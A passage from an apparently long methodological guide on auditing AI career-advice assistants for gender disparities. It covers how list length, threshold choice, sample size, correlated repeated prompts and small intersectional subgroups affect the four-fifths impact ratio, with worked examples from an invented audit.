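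The other two measures don't solve the problem, because the difference rises and then falls as the list grows, while the odds ratio moves steadily further from 1. Someone comparing the one-item and ten-item versions could use the ratio or the difference to report that the gap had narrowed, or the odds ratio to report that it had widened. With ten items, women are nearly four times as likely as men to get a list with no STEM career (about 11% versus 3%).

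The same thing happens when an employer lowers the pass mark on a test. *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, an article in Amstat News, gives an example in which 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The pass rates are 80% and 63%, a ratio of 0.79. If the pass mark is lowered and everyone's score stays the same, the failure rates fall to 5% and 13%, and the ratio of pass rates rises to 0.92. But the disadvantaged group goes from being 1.85 times as likely to fail to 2.6 times as likely. The article says the same of mortgage lending, where relaxing the criteria tends to reduce the relative difference in approval rates and increase the relative difference in rejection rates.

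The items in a real list are not drawn independently. A model that has just suggested software developer may be more likely to suggest data scientist next. In the extreme case, where each list is either all STEM or has none, the ratio stays at 0.67 however long the list is. A model that varies its suggestions may instead include one STEM career in nearly every list, which brings the ratio close to 1 at shorter list lengths than in the table. Longer lists also raise the ratio only slightly when a recommendation is rare. If each item has a 3% chance of being an engineering job for men and a 2% chance for women, the ratio rises from 0.67 with one item to only 0.70 with ten.

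List length can distort the ratio more if it differs between groups. If the assistant in the table gave men five careers and women seven, 83% of men and 79% of women would have at least one STEM career on their list, and the ratio would be 0.95 because the women's longer lists would hide most of the gap.

The first-item rule avoids these problems because it uses one career from every answer. The average share of items that are STEM also avoids them, because in this model it is 30% for men and 20% for women at any list length. An auditor using the any-item rule should first cut all lists to the same length, and should compare two assistants' ratios only if both assistants listed the same number of careers.

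### Whether any fixed number is defensible

In 1979 the EEOC and the other agencies said that the four-fifths rule only provided a basis for an initial inference and for requesting more information, and did not mean that the government would tolerate up to 20% discrimination. In their example of the borderline case, which section 4(D) leaves open, an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 48% of Hispanic applicants. The ratio is exactly 0.80, and the agencies did not count it as an indication of adverse impact.

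A simple threshold is useful in an audit because anyone with the two rates can check the result. Fixing the threshold in advance also prevents a company from deciding that 0.78 is acceptable after it has seen that result. A threshold of 0.75 or 0.85 would have the same advantages. The only reason to favor 0.8 is that it is familiar, but people who recognize it may take a ratio of 0.81 as proof that the company has complied with the law.

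People also use 0.8 because it is familiar, in places where nobody has argued for it. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software package for detecting bias, makes 0.8 the default for all the package's metrics, including ones unrelated to selection rates, though it advises users to consider whether their case needs a different standard. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper about the New York City audit law, proposes averaging the impact ratio over every possible share of candidates selected, which is a good way to keep the result from depending on one cut-off. It then applies 0.8 to the average, while acknowledging that there is no perfect way to choose a threshold.

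A stricter ratio such as 0.9 would flag the technical college, the police department that fired 90 officers and the women's rate in the invented audit. It would not flag the arrest-record policy, at 0.94. The best reason to be strict is that a gap may serve no purpose. Kayatta asked why an employer should keep a practice that meets no sufficient business need merely because it harms few people. The same question applies to an assistant that gives women fewer STEM recommendations than men who asked for the same thing, so a persona audit should compare the ratio with 1.

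In a usage audit, an assistant that simply followed users' stated interests could have a ratio of 0.72 for science. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would save the auditor from investigating every such assistant, but it would not be a good idea, because the auditor would be assuming the explanation that the audit is supposed to test.

An audit could also use graded bands instead of a single threshold. In 2020 the OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversaw federal contractors, published a scale for judging whether a gap in selection rates was practically significant. It rated practical significance as very unlikely for ratios above 0.9, unlikely from 0.8 to 0.9, likely from 0.7 to 0.8, and very likely below 0.7. With bands, small changes in the ratio near 0.8 matter less. In the invented audit, the ratio would drop below 0.8 if five of the 391 women had received a different first recommendation,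 and it makes little sense for five answers to decide whether anyone looks further.

In the same document, OFCCP used much lower thresholds for pay. It considered a pay gap of 2% to 5% likely to be practically significant and a gap above 5% very likely to be, while a 5% shortfall in selections would have been in the mildest band. The office evidently thought that the size of gap worth pursuing depends on what people are losing, which is hard to reconcile with one threshold for every use.

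A threshold in percentage points would correspond more directly to the number of people affected, since multiplying the difference in rates by the number of women in the invented audit gives the shortfall of 92 STEM recommendations. But a threshold of five points could never flag a field that the assistant recommends to fewer than 5% of men, such as aerospace engineering in the earlier example. The difference also has no customary threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines both measures and gives 0.80 as the cut-off for the ratio, but for the difference it says only that zero means parity.

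Ideally, the threshold would depend on harm. The First Circuit compared a small increase in a drug's mild side effects with an equal increase in deaths, and concluded that no single measure of size could show whether a gap mattered in practice. For career advice, a rough estimate of the harm would be:

choices changed = users in the group × difference in rates × chance that a recommendation changes a user's choice

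If one recommendation in 50 changed someone's choice, the gap in the invented audit would affect about two of the 1,150 women. With a million women and the same rates, it would affect 1,600, but the ratio would still be 0.81.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is one in 50 or one in 5,000, so a harm threshold would mostly reflect the auditor's guess. A threshold based on total harm would also miss small groups, whose totals are low even when each member is badly served. The estimate is more useful for deciding which of several gaps to investigate first.

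For a usage audit that counts first recommendations, 0.8 is a reasonable starting point when the reference group's rate is between about 20% and 55%. It allows a gap of up to 4 points at the bottom of that range and 11 at the top. The upper limit comes from arithmetic, because above about 56% an assistant with a ratio of exactly 0.8 for STEM answers would fall below the threshold if the auditor counted non-STEM answers instead. The lower limit is a judgment. Outside this range, the ratio for STEM answers needs at least one other measure alongside it.

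### What to report beside the ratio

The most useful addition is the two recommendation rates, with the number of people each is based on. A reader can use these to calculate every other measure in this section and to see whether a ratio of 0.75 comes from rates of 2% and 1.5% or 80% and 60%.

The auditor should also report the difference in percentage points, the shortfall in recommendations and the ratio for the opposite outcome. In the invented audit, the STEM recommendation rate is 42% for men and 34% for women, a ratio of 0.81 and a difference of 8 points. Women receive 92 fewer STEM recommendations than they would at the men's rate, and the ratio for non-STEM answers is 0.88. The auditor should also include a range to allow for chance.

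The odds ratio can go in a technical appendix. It gives the same result for either outcome, but readers easily mistake it for a ratio of rates. At the unselective employer, they could take an odds ratio of 0.30 to mean that Black applicants were 30% as likely to be hired, when they were 81% as likely.

If the assistant gives lists, the report should include the rule for counting a career as recommended and the average number of careers listed for each group. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.81 since the last audit because the assistant gave women better advice or because it added two careers to every list.

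## How many recommendations an audit needs

In the invented audit, the women's ratio of 0.81 is based on 391 STEM recommendations to women, and the nonbinary users' ratio of 0.69 is based on seven. If the auditor sampled another month of conversations, both ratios would change even if nobody had altered the assistant. The size of the change depends mainly on the number of people in each group. When an auditor sends many similar prompts, it also depends on how alike the answers are.

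### Gaps that arise by chance

*Testing for Discrimination in Employment Practices* (Follett and Welch, 1983) uses slips of paper to explain chance differences. An employer considers 20 Black and 80 white employees for promotion and promotes 6 of the Black employees and 44 of the white employees. The rates are 30% and 55%, so the impact ratio is 0.55. To test whether chance could explain this, someone writes "promoted" on 50 of 100 slips, mixes all the slips in a hat, and draws 20 blindfolded to stand for the Black employees. They repeat the draw many times and count how often the two groups' promotion rates differ by 25 percentage points or more.

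An employer that ignored race would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in about 8% of draws. By the usual 5% standard, the gap is not statistically significant, although the ratio is far below 0.8.

The 8% is the chance of seeing such a gap if the employer treated both groups equally. Follett and Welch warn against misreading it as the probability that treatment was equal. A result that is not significant doesn't show equality either. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) point out in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that a real difference can go undetected because the sample is too small.

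### An interval for the impact ratio

A confidence interval is more useful than a significance test because it gives the size of the gap as well as the uncertainty. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. Ratios of 0.5 and 2, which represent half and double the reference rate, are different distances from 1, but their logarithms are equally far from 0.

If *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the rate and number of people in the group of interest, and *p*₂ and *n*₂ are those of the reference group, the standard error of the log ratio is:

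standard error = √[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂*p*₂)]

The standard error measures how far the estimated log ratio typically differs from its true value by chance. The auditor adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval, then converts the ends of the interval from logs back to ratios.

| Step | Women | Nonbinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to men's rate | 0.810 | 0.694 |
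| Log of the ratio | −0.211 | −0.365 |
| Group's own term, (1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁*p*₁) | 0.00169 | 0.10119 |
| Men's term, (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂*p*₂) | 0.00115 | 0.00115 |
| Standard error (root of the sum) | 0.053 | 0.320 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 0.104 | 0.627 |
| Interval for the log ratio | −0.316 to −0.107 | −0.992 to 0.262 |
| Interval for the ratio | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.37 to 1.30 |

The four-fifths rule flags the gap between nonbinary users and men but not the gap between women and men, although the evidence for the women's gap is stronger. The interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's lies entirely below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the women's lower rate. The nonbinary users' true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the men's rate to well above it.

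Both intervals include 0.8, so the true ratio could be on either side of it. If the women's ratio stayed at 0.81, the auditor would need nearly 80 times as many men and women for the interval to exclude 0.8, so an audit of ordinary size cannot distinguish a ratio of 0.81 from one of 0.79.

Because *n*₁*p*₁ is the number of STEM recommendations the group received, precision depends more on that count than on the number of users. The seven recommendations to nonbinary users account for 99% of the squared standard error in their column, so sampling more men would hardly narrow the interval. Seven is also too few for the formula to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and exact methods are safer for a group of 24.

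Statisticians disagree about when to use logs. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) recommends an interval built directly on the ratio, except in small samples, where that interval behaves erratically. The choice barely matters for women, for whom the direct method gives 0.72 to 0.89, but it matters more for nonbinary users, for whom it gives 0.26 to 1.13. The article prefers the direct method because its lower limit is always lower, which makes it more cautious in housing cases, where the usual question is whether a ratio of rejection rates is above 1. An auditor looking for a low ratio of recommendation rates needs the upper limit instead. The log method's upper limit is higher, so it is more cautious for this purpose, which is a good reason to use it throughout.

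An auditor can also estimate how probable each value of the ratio is, as *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) does with Bayesian statistics. If the auditor starts with no view about the ratio, the figures in the table give a chance of roughly 41% for women and 67% for nonbinary users that the true ratio is below 0.8. The four-fifths rule therefore flagged the group more likely to have a true ratio below 0.8. But the chance that the true ratio is below 1 is over 99.9% for women and only about 87% for nonbinary users. Which group to examine first depends on whether the auditor wants to find large gaps or gaps that are almost certainly real.

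### How often the rule flags equal treatment

Suppose an assistant recommends STEM to men and women at the same true rate. In any one audit, one group's observed rate will usually be lower by chance, and sometimes it will be less than 80% of the other group's.

| People per group | False flags if both true rates are 30% | False flags if both true rates are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 69% |
| 100 | 30% | 60% |
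| 200 | 14% | 46% |
| 500 | 2% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

With 50 people per group and a recommendation rate of 30%, the rule flags an assistant that treats everyone alike nearly half the time. Rarer recommendations require many more people to avoid false flags equally well. If only 10% of users get the recommendation, as might happen with engineering alone, an audit with 200 people per group is about as unreliable as one with 50 at the higher rate.

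If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio falls below 0.8 about half the time, whether each group has 50 people or 50,000. The same is true of any threshold, which is one more reason not to treat 0.79 and 0.81 as different findings.

The rule also misses real gaps. If the true rates are 30% and 21%, the true ratio is 0.70. With 200 people per group, the measured ratio will still be above 0.8 in about 22% of audits. With 1,000 per group, this falls to about 4%.

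An auditor can calculate the sample size in advance by choosing the smallest gap worth detecting and the probability of detecting it. This probability is called power and is usually set at 80%. The table gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance that a 95% interval lies entirely below 1, or entirely below 0.8.

| True rates | True ratio | Per group, to show a ratio below 1 | Per group, to show a ratio below 0.8 |
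|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 0.50 | 130 | 280 |
| 30% and 21% | 0.70 | 380 | 2,700 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 870 | not possible |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 3,600 | not possible |

An audit needs many more people to show that women's rate of STEM recommendations is below four-fifths of men's than to show that it is lower than men's. If the true rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, it needs about seven times as many. An auditor who tests only for a ratio below four-fifths, at a one-sided 5% level, needs about 2,100 people per group instead of 2,700.

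### What the rule's statistical critics found

Statisticians and lawyers raised the problem of chance as soon as the agencies proposed the rule. According to an outline of a later study by Roth, Bobko and Switzer, the California committee that devised the rule chose a simple ratio partly because statistical tests might be too hard for many enforcement staff. In *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing*, Shoben (1978) objected that the ratio ignores sample size and proposed testing the difference between the two rates instead.

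Shoben's test divides the observed difference between two groups' pass rates by the difference that chance would typically produce if both groups had the pass rate for everyone combined. The result, *z*, is significant at the 5% level if it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. In the invented audit, *z* is 4.0 for the gap between men and women, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 15,000 audits. For nonbinary users, *z* is 1.3, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

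Spradlin and Drane (1978), in *Additional Comments on the Application of Statistical Analysis to Differential Pass-Fail Rates*, accepted Shoben's case for using statistics but showed that two respectable tests can disagree. In their example, 19 of 500 white employees and 1 of 150 Black employees pass a test. Shoben's method gives a *z* of 1.95, just short of significance. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the observed counts with those expected under equal rates, gives a significant result of 5.08 against a critical value of 3.84. Spradlin and Drane concluded that nobody should infer adverse impact when the tests disagree. That advice is too generous to employers, who could avoid an inference of adverse impact by finding one test that fell short of significance. The tests disagree because only one Black employee passed, and it would be better to use an exact test than to choose between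 two approximations.

A year later, Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated the rule's errors for samples from two and three groups over a range of true pass rates. In many situations, Greenberg found large errors both in flagging groups with equal chances of passing and in clearing groups with unequal chances. Boardman, in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, computed exact error probabilities for an employer that selects a fixed number of people. Greenberg's setup is closer to that of a career assistant, which has no fixed number of STEM recommendations to give out.

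Replacing the ratio with a significance test reduces false flags but misses more real gaps. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* reports that Morris and Lobsenz (2000) compared the test of the difference with one based on the log ratio and found that both had low power at the 5% level. They suggested a looser significance level or a one-sided test, but mainly proposed reporting the ratio with a confidence interval. In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared several more tests and found significance testing of limited value in small samples, also because of low power.

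Suppose an audit has 100 people per group. If the true rates are 30% and 21%, the four-fifths rule flags the gap about 71% of the time, while a two-sided test of the log ratio detects it about 30% of the time. If both true rates are 30%, the rule raises a false flag in 30% of audits and the test in only about 5%. An auditor who would follow up a flag with an afternoon of reading conversations may reasonably prefer the rule's errors, but a regulator about to open a case should prefer the test's.

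*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) tested the rule on simulated employers who hired in two stages. In the first study, minority and majority applicants came from populations with identical abilities, and the number of applicants was 200, 400 or 2,000. With 200 applicants, 24 of them (12%) from the minority, the rule raised a false flag 10% to 35% of the time. The invented audit also has 24 nonbinary users. Adding a significance test removed many of the false flags.

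In a second study, Roth and colleagues gave the groups realistic differences in average scores. Employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview failed the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Most of those flags were not due to chance, but they could not show whether the test was unfair or the groups really differed in what it measured.

The critics were right that a ratio alone is a poor guide when groups are small, but that doesn't justify replacing it with a significance test. The two measure different things, and Peresie (2009) notes in *Toward a Coherent Test for Disparate Impact Discrimination* that they frequently give opposite results. A confidence interval shows how large the gap might be and whether chance could explain it, which covers most of what both sides wanted.

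### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 observations

All these calculations assume that the recommendations are independent. This is roughly true in a usage audit if every user appears once, but it usually isn't in a persona audit, because the auditor sends many requests under the same name.

Suppose a model associates one woman's name with nursing and another with software. An auditor who collects five hundred answers under the first name can estimate that name's STEM rate precisely but learns little about women's names in general. The auditor wants to generalize to women, so the number of names matters as well as the number of answers.

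A short derivation shows how much. Code each answer as 1 if it recommends STEM and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer then has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the STEM recommendation rate. Let ρ be the correlation between any two answers under the same name, which makes their covariance ρ*v*. The variance of a sum is all the individual variances plus the covariances between every ordered pair, and *m* answers contain *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs:

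variance of the sum = *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent answers would have a variance of *mv*, so the bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same expression for repeated yes-or-no outputs from a language model. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would carry as much information.

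With ρ at 0.05, an auditor who collects 5,000 answers for each group could end up with very different amounts of information:

| Names per group | Answers per name | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 25.95 | 193 |
| 50 | 100 | 5.95 | 840 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.45 | 3,448 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

If the STEM recommendation rates were 42% for men's names and 34% for women's, an auditor who treated all 5,000 answers as independent would report an interval of 0.77 to 0.85 for the ratio of women's to men's rates. With ten names per group, the correct interval is about 0.63 to 1.05, and the gap is no longer significant. With 500 names per group, it is 0.76 to 0.86.

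At an average STEM rate of 30%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the true rates for individual names have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. Some women's names would get a STEM answer 20% of the time and others 40%.

Measured correlations between answers to the same or nearly the same prompt are much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were as informative as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule generated about 45 similar questions. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which gave a design effect of about 40. The benchmark was therefore about as informative as 130 independent questions.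 Accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

Answers to varied requests under one name should be less correlated than answers to one repeated prompt, so a ρ of 0.05 may be realistic for names. An auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot. Suppose a pilot sends 50 varied requests under each of 20 names and the average STEM rate is 30%. If all the names had the same true rate, their measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points by chance. If the measured standard deviation is 12 points, the extra variation implies a ρ of about 0.05.

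*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives some reason to trust such pilots. The study used school mathematics problems, with several variants of each template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The factor of increase predicted from pilot data on 15 other questions was 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Both factors are medians, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%, an error small enough for planning an audit.

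### Names, requests and repeats

The design effect limits how much repeated answers for the same name can increase the effective sample size. As the number of answers per name grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of names divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.05, each name is worth at most 20 independent observations. An auditor who needs 380 independent observations per group therefore needs at least 19 names per group, and one who needs 2,700 needs at least 135, however many answers they collect for each name.

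Suitable names may run out first. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* reports difficulty finding 40 for some combinations of gender and race. At this correlation, 40 names can provide the equivalent of at most 800 independent observations. Collecting 100 answers per name already gives about 670, and collecting 500 would raise that only to about 770.

The ceiling is lower still when the auditor repeats an identical prompt. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. The ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model. For the model with the least correlated ratings, doubling the number would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89, and more repetition could never raise it above 2. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's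 answers are, also makes repeats less informative. If an assistant puts "software developer" first in all 50 repeats of a prompt, the auditor should count them as one independent recommendation.

Collecting only one answer per prompt is also a problem, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 answers to a request for new uses for plastic bottles. Between 11% and 34% of the variance came from differences among answers by the same model to the same prompt. An auditor who compares two prompts using one answer each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

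*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two sources of error. If an auditor sends *N* different requests *K* times each, the variance of the average is:

variance = (variance between requests + variance between repeats ÷ *K*) ÷ *N*

Repeating a request reduces only the random variation in the model's answers, while adding new requests also reduces the variation between requests. If each answer costs the same, an auditor should add new requests and names before repeating old ones. A few repeats are still worth having, because without them the auditor cannot tell how much of the variation is random.

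An auditor can send the same request under both men's and women's names, whereas each name belongs to only one of the groups being compared. A request that mentions physics will then raise both groups' rates, so most of its effect cancels out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* used a similar design, in which every model answered every prompt. It notes that applying the design effect to comparisons between models would correct in the wrong direction.

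The cancellation requires every group to get every request. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally gave groups different applications in a side experiment, so collecting more answers there would only have narrowed the interval around an incorrect estimate.

Even with shared requests, the gap may vary from one request to another. A model might steer women away from engineering when they mention liking people but otherwise treat them the same as men. An audit can measure the average gap across ten request templates very precisely and still be wrong about what happens when real users write in their own words. Similarly, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more answers does not remove the effect of choosing one model, one temperature or one scoring method. The auditor has to vary those choices to learn how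 much they matter.

### Resampling by name

The design effect is useful for planning, but the analysis should use the data the auditor collected. The most direct method is a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the audit by drawing new samples from the original one. If there are 40 men's names and 40 women's, the auditor draws 40 men's names at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers for each name drawn. The auditor does the same for the women's names, calculates the impact ratio, and repeats all of this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the 95% confidence interval.

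The bootstrap should draw whole names. A program that draws individual answers will treat 20,000 answers from 40 names as 20,000 independent observations and return an interval that is far too narrow. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for comparing model evaluations, includes a function that draws whole clusters (here, names). Chandrahas cites earlier work by Miller in which allowing for clustering more than tripled the standard errors, which would make an interval more than three times as wide. If the auditor also wants to generalize beyond the requests in the audit, the bootstrap should redraw the requests too, keeping the men's and women's answers to each request together.

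A simpler method is to average the answers for each name and treat each average as one observation, so the number of observations is the number of names or other entities tested. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this because, with about two billion data points, almost any difference between individual answers would be statistically significant. Averaging discards nothing important if every name received the same requests equally often.

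Both methods become unreliable with few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit that varied a founder's name, education and university, used 36 names and found that answers differed between names by more than sampling noise. It used a wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every name in the sample and, for each name, randomly keeps or reverses the sign of all its answers' deviations from the predicted values. The audit used this method for every comparison. This was necessary for gender, which was fixed for each name, but stricter than necessary for education, which varied within names.

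Conversations can also cluster by user. If one person asks the assistant for career advice 30 times in a month, a usage audit that counts conversations instead of people will give that person's interests 30 times the weight of those of someone who asks once. The auditor should either sample one conversation per user or resample users instead of conversations in the bootstrap.

### When trivial gaps become significant

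Language models make it easy to collect enough data to detect gaps that hardly matter. If a company's assistant recommends STEM to 30.0% of men and 29.5% of women, with 100,000 users in each group, the ratio is 0.98, with an interval of 0.970 to 0.997, and the gap is statistically significant. With a million users in each group, a gap of just over a tenth of a percentage point would be significant.

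Suppose that a smaller company's assistant recommends STEM to 30% of men and 20% of women, with 50 users in each group. The ratio is 0.67, but the gap is not statistically significant. An auditor who relied on significance alone would pursue the larger company over a gap of half a percentage point and ignore the smaller one, whose measured gap is 20 times as large. A regulator who chose which companies to investigate this way would mostly select the ones with the most users.

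An auditor could still reasonably pursue the larger company, because its half-point gap means 500 fewer STEM recommendations among its 100,000 women, compared with five fewer at the smaller company. But the auditor can make that argument from the number of people affected, and a significance test adds only assurance that the gap is real.

A large sample helps if the auditor reads the whole interval. The larger company has good evidence that its overall gap is at most about 3%, which no audit of a few hundred people could show. The smaller company's interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.34, so its nonsignificant result is not evidence that the assistant treats women well.

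In a persona audit, a tiny but statistically significant gap shows that the model responds to the cue, provided the auditor has accounted for variation between names. A hundred thousand answers under 40 names cannot establish a gap of half a percentage point at ρ = 0.05, because they are equivalent to fewer than 800 independent observations. Even if the gap remains significant with enough names, the average may hide larger gaps on some requests. A half-point average could mean half a point on every request, or ten points on one request in 20 and none on the rest. The auditor can check by calculating the gap separately for each type of request, then testing any large one on new prompts.

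## Small and uneven subgroups

Doubling the size of the invented audit would add 2,350 men and women but only 24 nonbinary users, so the impact ratio for nonbinary users would still be very imprecise. An auditor who also divides users by race or age will have many more groups this small, and the four-fifths rule is least reliable for such small groups.

### Where small groups come from

Some categories are rare in any population, and combining characteristics creates more small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 5,000 diabetes patients. They included 2,689 women, 620 of whom were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. If 12%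 of the users in the invented audit were Black, there would be about 138 Black women but only about three Black nonbinary users.

Missing data makes the groups smaller still. If 80% of users state their gender and 70% state their race, and the two choices are independent, an auditor can place only 56% of users in a combined group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements Local Law 144, gives an example with 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Another 250 applicants are left out because their sex or race is unknown, and they outnumber the applicants in each of ten of the combinations. If people who withhold this information get different results from people who give it, the ratios for the known groups can be misleading.

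An auditor could avoid many small groups by comparing only men with women and one race with another. The agencies behind the four-fifths rule asked for only these comparisons. In the guidance reprinted as the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, they reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup such as Black women.

Recommendation rates can be equal across gender and across race but still fall below the four-fifths threshold when the two are combined. Suppose an assistant recommends STEM to 50% of White men and Black women and to 30% of White women and Black men, with 100 users in each group. Men, women, White users and Black users all have a rate of 40%, but the lowest subgroup rate is 0.60 of the highest.

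Lower ratios for combined groups also occur in practice. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models scored about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. For DeepSeek's R1, the lowest ratio was 0.85 by gender and 0.81 by race, but 0.62 for combinations of the two. The researchers work for Eightfold, a hiring software company whose own product was the fairest in the comparison by race and by combined group.

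Part of that drop is arithmetic. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the lowest subgroup rate can't be above the lowest group rate, and the highest subgroup rate can't be below the highest group rate. Splitting the groups therefore can't raise the worst ratio if every candidate appears in both analyses. In the Eightfold data, the worst ratio for OpenAI's o3-mini rose slightly, from 0.640 by race to 0.647 by combined group, presumably because some candidates gave their race but not their gender.

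### How much one answer matters

One changed answer moves a group's impact ratio by 1 ÷ (group size × reference rate). For the women in the invented audit, that is 0.002. For the 24 nonbinary users, it is 1 ÷ (24 × 0.42), or about 0.10, so each additional STEM recommendation would raise their ratio in large steps, from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.79 and then 0.89. Clearing the flag, which requires a ratio of at least 0.80, would have taken three more STEM recommendations.

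The agencies made some allowance for small numbers. In one of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant instead of a White one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The EEOC considered enforcement generally inappropriate when one different selection would reverse the result, unless the lower rate continued over time.

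The result for nonbinary users still stands under that test, because four more of them would have needed a STEM recommendation for their rate to exceed the men's. But a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the agencies' test rules out only the weakest evidence.

A real gap can also be impossible to establish when a group is small. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be before any result could be statistically significant. If 90% of people overall get the unfavorable outcome, even a group in which everyone gets it needs at least 35 members for the disadvantage to be significant at the 5% level.

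Suppose an assistant recommends engineering to 10% of its users but never to nonbinary users. An audit with 24 nonbinary users could not show this, because even with equal treatment there is about an 8% chance (0.9^24) that none of them would be recommended engineering.

### Choosing the reference group

The four-fifths rule compares each group's rate with the highest group rate. When groups are small, that rate may be the highest only by chance. The table is based on a hypothetical audit with 50 users in each group, where the assistant recommends STEM to every group at a true rate of 30%.

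| Number of groups | Typical lowest rate ÷ highest rate | Chance that the rule flags at least one group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 99% |
| 14 | 0.48 | Over 99.9% |

With eight groups, the lowest observed rate is typically only a little over half the highest, so the rule will almost certainly flag the assistant even though it treats everyone alike. The auditor would need about 860 users in each group to reduce the chance of a false flag to 5%. With only two groups, about 360 in each would be enough.

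A tiny group with a high rate can also change the results for large ones. Suppose the invented audit included ten users who wrote in another gender, and six of them received a STEM recommendation. Their rate of 60% would become the reference, and the ratios would fall to 0.70 for men and 0.57 for women, so the rule would flag both groups, a total of 2,350 users. A common safeguard, according to the compliance software company Mitratech, is to use as the reference the highest rate among groups that make up at least 2% of applicants.

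The auditor can also fix the reference group in advance. In the example with eight groups, comparing seven with a fixed eighth lowers the chance of a false flag from 99% to about 64%. The false-flag rate stays high because any of the seven can fall well below the reference by chance. A fixed reference also builds in an assumption about who is better off, so the auditor should look for ratios well above 1 as well as below 0.8.

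Ferrara and colleagues instead compare each group with everyone else, so nobody has to name an advantaged group, and even a tiny group has a large one to compare with. But each group then has a different reference rate, and a disadvantaged group may look better because its comparison group includes other disadvantaged people. In the invented audit, the nonbinary users' ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.77 because "everyone else" includes the women. With eight groups of 50 and equal true rates, this method would still falsely flag at least one group about 80% of the time.

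The best reference group for a career audit is usually the largest one, chosen before anyone has seen the results. In the invented audit, men are the largest group and also have the highest rate.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Significance tests also produce more false positives as the number of groups grows. If all the true rates are equal, seven independent tests at the 5% level will find at least one significant gap about 30% of the time, and 13 tests will do so about half the time.

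The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of seven tests has to meet a threshold of 0.7%. In the invented audit, 42% of the men received a STEM recommendation. By the standard exact test, the gap between them and a group of 24 would be significant on its own if four or fewer of the 24 (at most 17%) received one. As one of seven tests, it would be significant only if three or fewer did (at most 12.5%). Large groups can usually still show a significant gap after the correction, but small ones have little chance of doing so.

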